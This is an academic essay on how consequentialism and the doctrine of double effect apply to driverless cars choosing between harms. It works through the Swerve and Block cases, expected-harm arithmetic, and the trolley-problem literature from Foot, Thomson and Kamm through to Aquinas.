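# Consequentialism and double effect in machine decisions that risk harming people

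## The choice between harms and the distinctions it involves

Consequentialism and the principle of double effect are two accounts of when someone may act in a way that will hurt or kill another person. Consequentialists consider only how good or bad the outcome is. Defenders of double effect also consider whether the person acting aimed at the harm or merely expected it. Moral philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind, but engineers have since built machines that act without a human operator. The people who program these machines must decide in advance what a machine will do when every available option may injure someone. The standard example is the driverless car.

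### Swerve and Block

Two imagined cases show most of what the parties disagree about. In the first, called Swerve, a driverless car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing with five people on it. The car will kill all five if it stays on course, or one person standing beside the road if it swerves.

In the second case, Block, the driverless car is working properly. A runaway lorry is heading for five people and will kill them. The driverless car can stop the lorry only by pushing another car, with one person inside, into the lorry's path, and the collision will kill that person. The other car is so light that, without its occupant's weight, the lorry would knock it aside and hit the five. This detail is artificial, but without it someone could reply that the car alone saves the five and that the occupant merely happens to be inside.

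Both are forced-choice dilemmas, which are imagined cases where the options are fixed, the outcomes are known and every option involves harm. Critics of the format include Barbara Fried, who objects to its dominance in recent moral philosophy. Lillehammer reviews her objection in *The Trolley Problem*.

In both cases, five people die if the driverless car does not intervene and one dies if it does. The cases differ in the part that the one person plays. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) supplied a simple test, which is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before it acted. In Swerve it could, because an empty verge would do just as well, but in Block it could not, because the lorry stops only by hitting the car with the occupant in it.

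### The terms

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act, rule or policy depends only on how good its outcomes are. Applied directly to single acts, and with nothing at stake except the lives, it gives one answer to both cases. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes act consequentialists as people who believe that, insofar as more survivors are the greater good, it is always right to do what brings about their survival. So the car should swerve, and it should also push. (A consequentialist who assesses rules or policies has more to consider, such as what would follow if every car on the road had software that shoved other cars about.)

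An intended harm is one that the agent aims at, either for itself or as a means to something else. A foreseen harm is a side effect that the agent expects to cause but that does not help achieve the aim. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) points out in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that people can intend a means with regret, since they may wish they did not need it and still choose it for the sake of the end. In Swerve, the death beside the road is a side effect, because the manoeuvre still achieves its purpose if the person there leaps clear. In Block, the crash that crushes the occupant is the means, because the rescue fails if the occupant jumps out in time.

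Block involves an intended harm whether or not the rescuer intends the occupant's death, because being crushed in a collision is already a harm. The rescuer needs the lorry to hit the occupant but does not strictly need the occupant to die, so one could argue that the death is only a side effect. Foot discusses a similar argument in which cavers, trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth, propose to dynamite him out and say they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought this excuse ridiculous and thought defenders of double effect would reject it too, but added that they would have trouble saying where the line falls. Philosophers now call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear solution has emerged.

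Doing and allowing is a different distinction, between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. People often confuse it with the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, and the two often coincide, but a person can cause a harm without intending it or intend a harm that he only allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a motorist who drives into one person to avoid killing a larger number. He has killed that person, though he did not intend the death. A man who watches a child drown because he wants to inherit the child's fortune intends a death that he only allows.

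Most writers on these cases would say that the car in Swerve kills five people if it stays on course, rather than merely letting them die, even though it makes no new movement. Thomson later imagined a motorist whose brakes fail with five people on the street ahead. In the passage that Kamm quotes, she concludes that if he just takes his hands off the wheel, he runs them down and kills them. If the same is true of software, Swerve is a choice between killing five and killing one, whereas Block is a choice between killing one and allowing a lorry to kill five.

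So Swerve and Block differ in two respects, and anyone who judges them differently still has to say which one matters. Two further cases help to separate the two. In Thomson's Bystander at the Switch, a person beside the track can turn a runaway trolley (a tram) away from five people and towards one. She would kill the one as a side effect, but if she did nothing she would only let the five die. In Kamm's Driver Topple, the trolley's driver will kill five people unless he presses a button that tips a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Thomson's Fat Man, in the last row below, is the older version, in which someone on the footbridge would have to push him.

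| Case | If the agent does not intervene | If the agent intervenes, harm to the one is |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | the agent kills five | a side effect |
| Bystander at the Switch | the agent lets five die | a side effect |
| Driver Topple | the agent kills five | a means |
| Block, Fat Man | the agent lets five die | a means |

Kamm thinks it is permissible to turn the trolley in Bystander at the Switch but impermissible to press the button in Driver Topple. If she is right about both, the difference between killing and letting die cannot fully explain which choices are permissible. It does not follow that double effect explains the rest, because Kamm also thinks the driver may not set off a bomb to stop the trolley when a fragment will kill a bystander, even though that death would be a side effect.

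A constraint is a moral limit on what people may do, even when crossing it would lead to a better outcome. Kamm stresses that a constraint has priority over the good one could do and is not just another consideration to weigh against it, so people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. A constraint against killing someone as a means would rule out pushing the car in Block, even though four more people would then die. Whether a constraint is absolute is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional Catholic applications of double effect absolutely prohibit intentionally killing the innocent, while secular versions may claim only that intended harm needs a stronger justification than foreseen harm.

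### Where the cases come from

The trolley problem arose from an argument about abortion. Catholic writers had used double effect to permit a hysterectomy that a pregnant woman needed, arguing that the surgeon foresaw the death of the fetus but did not intend it. They had also used it to forbid crushing a child's skull to save a mother in labour. To many outsiders this looked like sophistry. Foot wanted to know whether the principle had any merit, so she looked for parallel cases involving adults.

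Foot compares two cases. In the first, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Both cases offer a choice between one life and five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, and the same people are appalled at the thought of framing the innocent man. Double effect seemed to explain the difference, since the judge aims at a death and the driver does not. Foot remarks that if the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not then kill him, whereas the judge would have to kill the innocent man if he survived.

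Foot had once found the argument for double effect conclusive. By 1967 she had come to explain these cases by a different distinction, between negative duties (not to injure people) and positive duties (to help them), with the negative duties in general stricter. The driver faces two negative duties, cannot keep both, and should do the least injury he can. The judge would be breaking a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Her chief evidence against double effect was the case of a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, when the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, like the death on the track, yet she thought the hospital plainly could not go ahead. The difference between intending and foreseeing does not explain that verdict, but the distinction between duties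 does, because the hospital would injure one patient to help others.

Applied to the driverless car, Foot's account and double effect support the same verdicts for different reasons. On Foot's account, the car in Swerve faces people it should avoid injuring whichever way it goes, so it should hit as few as possible. That reasoning does not justify pushing in Block, where the five need help. Foot concluded only that someone who rejects double effect need not let "the size of the evil" decide every case. She left open whether saving a large enough number of lives could ever justify injuring one person.

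In a short reply printed directly after Foot's paper in the *Oxford Review*, Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether a person who cannot rescue everybody must rescue the larger number, which Foot had treated as obvious. Suppose someone takes a boat to one person stranded on a rock and leaves several stranded on another. Anscombe asked which of the several he has wronged. Her example concerns help rather than killing, so it is not a direct objection to swerving, but it shows that the claim that "five is worse than one" was disputed from the start.

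Nine years later, Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, named the puzzle the trolley problem in Foot's honour and challenged Foot's solution. By Lillehammer's account, she replaced the driver with a passenger who had not set the trolley in motion. The passenger can either let five people die by doing nothing or kill one by turning the trolley. Foot's ranking of duties should forbid him to turn it, but Thomson held that he may. She concluded that nobody can settle practical questions by mechanically applying the distinction between killing and letting die.

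Thomson introduced the bystander in her 1985 paper, placing the agent beside the track with a switch rather than on the trolley. She contrasted the bystander with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs. To explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, Thomson proposed that the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, without using means that themselves violate that person's rights. Shoving a man off a footbridge in front of the trolley fails the second condition, because it would wrong him even if the trolley then missed. Pushing an occupied car into the road would presumably fail it too.

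Thomson did not think that her own vanishing test settled what is permissible. In her loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would reach them from the other direction if the body of the one, a very heavy man, did not stop it. The bystander therefore needs the man to be there in order to save the five. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, and she held that the bystander may still turn the trolley. Any view that makes permissibility depend entirely on whether the victim is used as a means has to account for this case.

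In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about whether the bystander may turn the trolley. She added a third option, in which the bystander could turn it onto herself, and argued that a person who would not sacrifice her own life in this way may not sacrifice a stranger's, even when the third option is missing. Kamm defends a view close to Thomson's earlier one. The reversal has little effect on Swerve, since Thomson still thought that a driver, who would otherwise kill the five, may turn.

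### Three positions

A strict act consequentialist has no trolley problem in Foot's or Thomson's sense, because they see no basic moral difference between the paired cases to explain. When machines make the decisions, the disagreement also involves a third party.

Consequentialists hold that a machine should take the option with the least expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. On this view, if only the lives are at stake, the machine should swerve in Swerve and push in Block.

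Defenders of double effect hold that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The act must meet four conditions, one of which is that there is a proportionate reason for causing the harm. Most defenders would therefore let the car swerve, and none would treat pushing someone as morally equivalent to swerving.

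A third group holds that the error comes earlier, in presenting the design of a machine as a forced choice between victims at all.

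## The consequentialist case for minimising expected harm

Consequentialists can write the calculation they want from a machine as one formula:

expected harm of an option = Σ (probability of each outcome, given that option × harm in that outcome)

The machine then takes the option with the lowest total.

### Swerve and Block with numbers

In Swerve, as first described, everyone the car hits dies. Real collisions are less certain, so suppose that each of the five people on the crossing has a 0.3 chance of dying if the car stays on course, while the one person beside the road has a 0.9 chance of dying if it swerves. Counting only deaths, the expected harm is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 deaths for staying and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 deaths for swerving. A car that minimises expected harm therefore swerves, even though this will probably kill the person beside the road and each person on the crossing would probably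 have survived if it had stayed on course.

Suppose the brakes have only partly failed, and braking harder would cut the risk to each of the five to 0.15. Staying would cause 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 expected deaths, which is less than 0.9, so the car stays. The answer changes when the risk to each of the five passes 0.18, because 5 × 0.18 = 0.9.

Under the rule of minimising expected harm, only the total expected harm matters. A 30 per cent chance that five people all die together and an independent 30 per cent chance of death for each of them both come to 1.5 expected deaths, although the probability that at least one person dies is 30 per cent in the first case and about 83 per cent in the second. Unlike rival rules, this one gives no weight to equality or to whoever is worst off.

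The same figures give the same answer in Block. If the lorry would give each of the five a 0.3 chance of dying, and the collision would give the occupant of the other car a 0.9 chance, the totals are again 1.5 and 0.9, so the driverless car should push. The formula counts how likely a death is and how bad it is, but not whether the death is a means or a side effect, or whether the car causes or allows it. A consequentialist programmer could not solve this by adding "wrongful pushing" as an extra harm. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, defines consequentialism partly by the thesis that people can rank outcomes as better or worse without first deciding which acts are right, and a penalty for wrongful pushing would require deciding first that pushing is wrong.

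### Reasons to count

A human driver whose brakes fail is frightened and has only a second or two to react. Nobody expects her to do calculations, and most people would forgive her for steering the wrong way. Programmers don't have that excuse, because they have months to think and are choosing a policy for every crash of that kind that their cars will ever have. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) discusses the work of the legal scholar Jeffrey Gurney, who adds that a computer could work out the expected value of each option faster and more reliably than a human.

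Over many crashes, expected deaths turn into something close to a body count. If a fleet of cars meets the first version of Swerve a thousand times, a policy of staying on course will kill about 1,500 people and a policy of swerving will kill about 900. Someone who refuses to count lives still has to give the cars some policy, and if it is the first one, 600 more people die. Consequentialists want to know what could justify that. (The 900 are people who would otherwise have been safe, and several of the objections below start from there.)

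People can also reach the rule from self-interest. Nyholm reports an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that starts from the fact that nobody knows what place they will occupy in a future crash. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the six people in Swerve has a 5/6 × 0.3 = 0.25 risk of death if the car stays and a 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15 risk if it swerves. Her risk is the expected number of deaths divided by six, so minimising expected deaths also minimises her risk. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, point out that the economist John Harsanyi had used much the same reasoning to argue for distributing resources on utilitarian lines.

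Gogoll and Müller also explain why she should not want buyers to choose their own settings. Each buyer does better with a car that puts its occupants first, whatever the others buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone is at greater risk than if all the cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they conclude that the harm-minimising setting should be compulsory.

The premise of equal chances is doubtful for actual people, since someone who never rides in cars knows that she will never be the passenger. Harsanyi's version avoids this problem by morally requiring people to choose as if ignorant of their own position, but then the argument no longer rests on self-interest alone. Nyholm would rather not appeal to self-interest at all. He says that after a crash, people will want to know whether some moral value directly justified what the car did.

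Hübner and White raise a more serious difficulty, using John Harris's survival lottery. Harris imagines a society in which everyone has a number, and doctors kill whoever's number comes up so that their organs can save two or more patients. Everybody's chance of a long life improves, so the argument from not knowing one's place seems to support the lottery as well. A consequentialist can reply that people would live in terror of the lottery, which is itself a large harm. That may be true, but this reply makes the wrongness of killing a healthy person depend on how frightened everyone else would be.

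### One theory for every machine

Della Foresta claims more broadly that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for the ethics of any machine that acts on its own. Machines already pursue goals, and a computer can calculate which action has the best consequences. Above all, he thinks, consequentialism always yields an answer, whereas a theory with several independent duties may leave the machine with two that conflict. He finds promise in a proposal to derive a machine's rules from Kant's test of whether everyone could act on them, but objects that it cannot rank two rules that conflict. A car at speed cannot deal with such a conflict by stopping to call for help, as a supervised machine could.

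Della Foresta imagines a crowded motorway where driverless car A carries five people, driverless car B in the next lane carries one, and a car with a human driver speeds out of control towards A. If A does nothing, or brakes or accelerates sharply, at least five people will be harmed and other vehicles may crash too. But A and B can communicate, so B drives itself off the road, A moves into the empty lane, and perhaps only B's occupant is hurt. This plan would fail if B's manufacturer had programmed it to protect its own occupant in all circumstances. He concludes that all such machines need to use the same impartial theory.

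The example does not separate consequentialism from double effect, though. B clears the lane by leaving it, whether or not anyone is inside, so by Thomson's vanishing test the occupant's injury is a side effect and the case resembles Swerve. Always having an answer is also a fairly modest virtue, since "always brake in lane" and a list of duties in strict order of priority have it too. Consequentialism gives no single answer when two options tie, or when consequentialists disagree about how many broken legs are as bad as a death. Della Foresta gives good reason to want a procedure that always produces an answer, but much less reason to think it must be consequentialist.

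### Single acts and whole policies

So far the car has applied the rule crash by crash. This is act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own outcome. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rule that would have the best outcome if everyone followed it. Designers and governments can assess a software policy in the same way, which can lead them to choose different software than they would under act consequentialism.

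Gurney thinks that utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with happiness and suffering, would program every car to crash in whatever way has the best expected outcome. Nyholm is less sure. Surveys suggest that many people would rather not buy a car that might sacrifice them, and those who don't buy one will keep driving themselves. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, the better policy may be to sell cars that protect their owners.

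Owner-protecting cars could save more lives than harm-minimising ones even if they sold only slightly better, as some invented figures show. Suppose a country would have 100 road deaths a year if humans drove every car, 20 if every car were driverless and minimised harm, and 22 if every car were driverless and protected its owner, and that deaths fall in proportion to the share of cars that are driverless. If half the population would accept harm-minimising cars, there will be 50 + 10 = 60 deaths. If 90 per cent would accept owner-protecting cars, there will be 10 + 19.8, or about 30, which is half as many even though these cars do more harm in crashes. If only 52 per cent accepted them, there would still be slightly fewer deaths than with harm-minimising cars, at about 59.

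It is uncertain whether driverless cars that put their occupants first would sell better. Nyholm recounts that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said in 2016 that the company's driverless cars would always do so, then had to retract the statement after a public outcry. Utilitarians need not favour either compulsory settings or settings that owners choose. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* offers utilitarian arguments, among others, against both.

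Part of the disagreement is about whose act to judge. Nyholm asks whether the agent is the car, its designer or the regulator who lets it onto the road. Choosing software is also an act, so an act consequentialist designer should choose the software with the best total effects, including its effect on sales, even if the car will sometimes pick the worse of two crashes. Nyholm also mentions that it might do the most good to assure buyers that the car will protect them, and then have it crash in whatever way minimises harm. The public would presumably find out after a few crashes, and sales would suffer.

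Governments must first decide whether to allow driverless cars at all. The German ethics code, quoted in Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, holds that licensing automated vehicles is not justifiable unless they promise to reduce harm. This condition compares one transport system with another and does not settle what a car should do in Swerve.

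Templeton, in *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, applies similar reasoning to testing on public roads. Templeton, who once worked on Google's driverless cars, asked a friend whether 100 deaths during testing would be acceptable if the finished cars then saved a million lives, and the friend said no. Templeton thinks people give this answer because they picture individual tragedies when they should be comparing risks. He measures these risks in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. He estimates that every day of delay adds 1.5 billion micromorts worldwide, or 1,500 expected deaths, while all the prototypes together would create only 100,000 micromorts, or a tenth of an expected death, even if they drove very badly.

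The second figure looks too low, since one of Uber's test cars had already killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The first depends on the assumption that a day's delay at the start postpones all the later benefits by a day, which Templeton admits is approximate. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of 15,000, so both could be badly wrong without changing the result.

Reasoning about policies can also support fixed prohibitions. Hübner and White observe that a car that never swerves into neighbouring lanes is easier for other road users to predict than one that follows a complicated cost-benefit calculation. If predictability prevents enough crashes, a rule consequentialist has reason to forbid that kind of swerving, and perhaps to forbid pushing in Block as well. She and a defender of double effect would then want the same software for Block, but for different reasons.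 If allowing cars to push did no damage elsewhere, however, she would have to allow it.

### The rider with the helmet

Noah Goodall, an early writer on self-driving car crashes, described a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would have a 0.4 probability of killing the rider with the helmet and a 0.8 probability of killing the rider without one. A car that minimises expected harm would then hit the rider with the helmet. She could object that the car hits her because she took care to protect herself, and people who buy safer cars could make the same complaint.

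An act consequentialist can accept this, because hitting the rider without a helmet is twice as likely to kill someone. Rule consequentialists have a better reply. If riders learn that wearing a helmet makes them a target, some will stop wearing one, and helmets also protect people in ordinary crashes. Suppose the forced choice comes up 100 times a year, so that hitting the helmeted rider each time saves 40 lives, and that 10,000 helmeted riders a year crash in other ways, with the same risks of death. If 1 per cent of them stop wearing helmets, 100 riders each face an extra 0.4 chance of dying, and the 40 extra deaths cancel the gain. If more than 1 per cent stop, the software should ignore helmets.

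This reply reaches the right answer, but for a reason that might not hold. Riders might never hear about the software, or might think such crashes are too rare to worry about. In that case, the best policy on this reasoning would be to aim at the rider with the helmet. But someone who thought that policy was unfair to the careful rider is unlikely to change her mind on learning that other riders still wear their helmets.

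### Numbers and persons

A more general complaint is that adding up harms treats people as interchangeable. Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, argues that numbers alone cannot justify killing a smaller group of people to avoid killing a larger one, because killing them for that reason disrespects their humanity. Scharding considers four policies: killing fewer people, protecting passengers, showing equal concern for survival, and recognising everyone's interests. Scharding defends the last and expects that following it will probably also mean killing fewer people, though not because of the numbers alone.

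Consequentialists can answer that counting is their way of respecting people. Each of the six people in Swerve counts once, and someone who gives no weight to the people on the crossing beyond the first is treating them as if they were not there. If, as Scharding expects, the preferred algorithm usually kills fewer people, it will usually do what a harm-minimising car would do, which narrows the practical disagreement. Where it kills more, Scharding needs a justification that the additional victims could accept, and not wanting to decide by numbers alone does not seem to be enough.

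Hübner and White think harm minimisation misses the difference between people involved in an impending crash and people who are not. They suggest two definitions of an uninvolved person. The first covers anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action. The second covers anyone who could reasonably expect to be safe where they were and had not accepted the dangers of traffic, like a customer in a roadside café.

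Hübner and White take the second approach from Thomson. In one of her examples, a trolley is heading for five track workers who were warned of the danger and are paid extra for it. The mayor has invited a picnicker to have lunch on the other track and guaranteed that it is safe. Thomson thinks that if the mayor must decide where the trolley goes, the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the workers do, and he should let the five die. A car that minimises expected harm would ignore the warning, the extra pay and the guarantee, unless they affected someone's chance of survival.

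Hübner and White would protect the uninvolved with a constraint and minimise harm among everyone else. In Swerve, the constraint seems to keep the car heading for the five, because the one person is beside the road. This is hard to defend by what people can reasonably expect, since people on a crossing can expect to be safe too. Arguing from what would happen if the car took no action works only if staying on course counts as failing to help the five. Hübner and White acknowledge that Foot might not accept this, because her driver injures someone whichever way he steers. Their constraint is more convincing in Block, where the occupant of the other car is in no danger until the driverless car pushes her into it.

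### What the car does not know

All these calculations assume that the car has figures like 0.3 and 0.9. Della Foresta considers the objection that a consequentialist machine would have to be virtually omniscient. He replies that people can act as consequentialists without being omniscient, and that a machine only has to be as ethical as a human. It can also use shortcuts, such as concentrating on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant consequences.

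The rule can handle ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the car in Swerve cannot see the roadside clearly, and there is a 0.9 probability that one person is standing there and a 0.1 probability that eight are. The expected number of people is 1.7, and each would face a 0.9 risk of death, so swerving would cause 1.53 expected deaths. Staying would cause 1.5, so the car stays. If it were certain that only one person was there, swerving would cause 0.9 expected deaths and the car would swerve.

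Minimising expected harm becomes unreliable when the probabilities are guesses. If the true risk to each of the five is 0.15 and the car's estimate is 0.3, it will swerve towards someone it should have left alone. Hübner and White argue that fixed constraints handle this uncertainty better because they depend less on calculating consequences. A consequentialist who expects frequent errors could agree and program the car simply to brake in its lane.

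Better sensors would improve the probability estimates, but they would not measure how bad each harm is. In the version of Swerve where harder braking cuts each of the five people's risk of death to 0.15, suppose each of them also has a 0.6 chance of a severe injury, while the person beside the road would either die or escape unhurt. Staying then leads to 0.75 expected deaths and three expected severe injuries, while swerving leads to 0.9 expected deaths. The two options tie if a severe injury is one-twentieth as bad as a death. If it is worse than that, the car should swerve, and if it is less bad, the car should stay. Someone has to choose that weight before the car goes on sale, and they cannot use the expected-harm rule to choose it.

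## Double effect in Aquinas and the Aristotelian tradition

A philosopher in the Aristotelian tradition would not expect a formula to determine how many severe injuries are as bad as a death. Aristotle thought such questions needed practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances, which people acquire through experience. He did not state a principle of double effect, but the writers who developed one relied on his accounts of voluntary action, choice and practical wisdom, and the principle is hard to understand without them.

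### The captain in the storm

For Aristotle, an action is voluntary when it starts in the agent and the agent knows the relevant circumstances. It is involuntary when it results from force or ignorance, as when the wind carries someone off. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he discusses two cases that are harder to classify. In one, a tyrant will kill a man's parents and children unless the man does something shameful. In the other, people on a ship in a storm throw the cargo into the sea to save themselves. Nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, Aristotle says, but any sensible person would do it here. He calls these actions mixed and thinks they are more like voluntary ones, because they are worth choosing at the time.

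In *Aristotle and Double Effect*, Di Nucci argues that the ship's captain is not an early example of double effect, though he resembles one in causing a loss he regrets for the sake of a greater good. The captain saves the ship by making it lighter, so getting rid of the cargo is his means. Di Nucci compares him with a second captain who throws the same cargo overboard because it is alcohol and he disapproves of it. The two men have different goals, but both intend to throw the cargo into the sea. The first captain's act is acceptable because people may sacrifice cargo as a means. If he lightened the ship by throwing a sailor overboard, his act would be much closer to Block.

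Michael Pakaluk thinks Aristotle's cases and double effect concern the same class of actions, those in which two goods have become so entangled that the agent can preserve the greater only by destroying the lesser. Di Nucci objects that this is also true of the surgeon who kills a healthy visitor to save five patients, and of Foot's judge. If double effect allows those acts, it no longer differs from utilitarianism.

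Pakaluk also considers the man who refuses to obey the tyrant. The man foresees his family's death but does not intend it, so his refusal fits double effect better than the captain's act does. Aristotle says there may be some acts that a person should die in terrible suffering rather than commit, but he does not connect this to a distinction between means and side effects. Aquinas is the first writer usually credited with doing so.

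Aristotle's account of choice mattered more to the later tradition. He says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and he thinks people's choices indicate their character better than their actions do.

### Aquinas on self-defence

Most histories of double effect start with *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article in the *Summa Theologiae* by the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had objected to killing an attacker to save one's own life, unless one was a soldier or held public office. Aquinas permits self-defence and says that Augustine was condemning only people who intend to kill.

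Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". He claims that what the agent intends determines what kind of moral act it is. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save himself, that intention does not make his act wrong, since every creature naturally tries to stay alive.

The act can still be wrong if it is out of proportion to its purpose. A man who could stop his attacker with a shove may not stab him. Aquinas compares the force used with the force needed for defence. He does not ask the defender to weigh one life against another, which would be little help with one life on each side. He adds, however, that people have a stronger duty to look after their own lives than other people's.

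Private citizens may not intend to kill, even in self-defence. Soldiers and officers of the law may do so only for the common good, and they sin if they act from private hatred.

In the next article, Aquinas says that people who kill by accident are guilty if they were doing something unlawful or failed to take due care, so a lack of intention is not a complete excuse. By this standard, a company that sold driverless cars with badly tested brakes could not excuse the deaths in Swerve by saying it never meant to hurt anyone.

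Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas already held the later principle of double effect. According to Mangan's *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), the dispute depends on what Aquinas meant by the Latin verb *intendere*. If he used it only for an agent's ultimate goal, he meant that a defender may not kill for the sake of killing but may kill as a means of saving himself. The sixteenth- and seventeenth-century theologians Soto, Vasquez and Lessius understood him this way, and Vicente Alonso defended their reading at length in a dissertation published in 1937. Cardinal Cajetan, who wrote a commentary on the *Summa* early in the sixteenth century, thought that *intendere* covered means as well. In his example, a doctor intends the patient's health and the medicine that will restore it, but not the weakness that the medicine causes.

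Mangan agrees with Cajetan that *intendere* covers means as well as ultimate goals. His best argument comes from the exception for soldiers and officers, who kill as a means to the common good and whom Aquinas describes as intending to kill. If *intendere* covered only ultimate goals, Aquinas would be allowing officials to kill for killing's sake, which is the opposite of what he says about them. Mangan's reading is therefore probably right, and it implies that Aquinas forbids a private citizen to kill even as a means of saving himself.

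A man who saves himself by running his attacker through with a sword still seems to kill as a means. Di Nucci thinks he does, so the most famous example of double effect would fail one of the principle's own conditions. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, answers that the defender plans to make the attacker harmless. A blow that only stunned the attacker would have worked just as well, so neither his injury nor his death is part of the plan.

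### The four conditions

Aquinas was writing about attackers, but no one in Swerve or Block is an attacker. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he says it is never lawful to kill the innocent. Mangan thinks Cajetan was the first to apply double effect explicitly to innocent people, and by the early seventeenth century Catholic theologians commonly applied it to people who die as a side effect of war. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of the Carmelite friars at Salamanca known as the Salmanticenses, stated the principle generally enough to apply to any moral question, although he was writing about illicit sexual pleasure. The French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury included a modern version in an 1850 textbook, and theologians have used similar versions since.

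In Mangan's formulation, a person may do something that she foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good, or at least morally indifferent, because of its object.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good effect.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

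The second and third conditions seem to repeat each other, since people intend their means as well as their ends. Mangan takes the second to be about the agent's ultimate goal. Suppose the one person beside the road in Swerve is the driver's business rival, and the driver swerves because he wants the rival dead. The rival's death doesn't help save the five, so the driver meets the third condition, but he fails the second.

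Gury interprets the third condition very strictly. He says that nobody may do even slight evil to bring about good, or tell a lie even to save a life. Amputation looks like a counterexample, because the surgeon removes a leg as a means of saving the patient. Peter Cataldo, writing in Health Care Ethics USA, follows Aquinas in replying that disease has changed what the limb is to the body, so the surgeon does not intend the loss of a part that belongs to a healthy whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies more simply that people may often cause harm as a means to a good end, as surgeons and dentists do. On that view, the third condition applies only to certain grave harms, such as the death of an innocent person.

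Many modern writers add a duty to minimize the side effect. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* partly includes this duty in its second condition, under which an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political theorist Michael Walzer goes further and argues that agents must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up part of the benefit, to reduce the harm they cause to others.

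### The object of the act

Aquinas assesses an act by its object, its end and its circumstances, and a serious fault in any of them makes the act wrong. The object is what the agent chooses to do, described as her reason presents it. "Turning a steering wheel" does not identify the object, because people turn steering wheels both to park and to run someone over. The agent's further goal, or end, does not identify it either. When someone steals money to give to a hospital, the object is taking what belongs to another person, and the end is giving to the hospital.

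If agents could describe their acts by their goals alone, the first condition would never exclude anything. Foot's judge, for example, could describe the execution as preventing a riot. Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, argues that Aquinas's account of object and end does not allow agents to redescribe their acts by their good overall aims. In Block, then, "saving five people" describes only the rescuer's goal, and the chosen act is pushing an occupied car in front of a lorry.

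A circumstance can also become part of the object. The place of a theft is usually only a circumstance, but Aquinas thought stealing from a holy place was a different kind of act, sacrilege. The occupant of the car in Block is part of the object in much the same way, because the rescuer needs her weight to stop the lorry. It is less clear whether the person beside the road in Swerve is part of the object, and defenders of double effect disagree about this.

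Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis, who developed what critics named the new natural law theory, hold a narrower view of what an agent chooses. They include only her end and the steps she thinks necessary to reach it. This is one response to the problem of closeness. Moschella, who shares their view, applies it to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades. On this view, he chooses to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body, but he does not choose his death, even though he is almost certain to die. Other Thomists are unconvinced, and *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* argues that Grisez and Finnis depart from Aquinas's own teaching on self-defence.

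### Proportionate reason

The Salmanticenses applied the fourth condition by asking whether a prudent man would judge that the agent could not refrain from acting without serious loss. They did not read it as an instruction to calculate expected harm, though it can sound like one. They said the reason for acting must be stronger when the bad effect is worse, more certain, more closely connected to the act or harder to prevent once the act has begun. Gury added that an agent with less right to perform the act needs a stronger reason.

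The consequentialist formula also includes the size and probability of the harm, but not the closeness of the connection or the agent's right to act. The Salmanticenses gave no numbers for combining these factors. They thought that more detailed general rules were impossible and that people should consult theologians who had studied the particular kind of case. Proportionate reason is therefore a matter for practical wisdom. The condition determines only whether a reason is good enough to permit an act, whereas consequentialists use the formula to find the best option.

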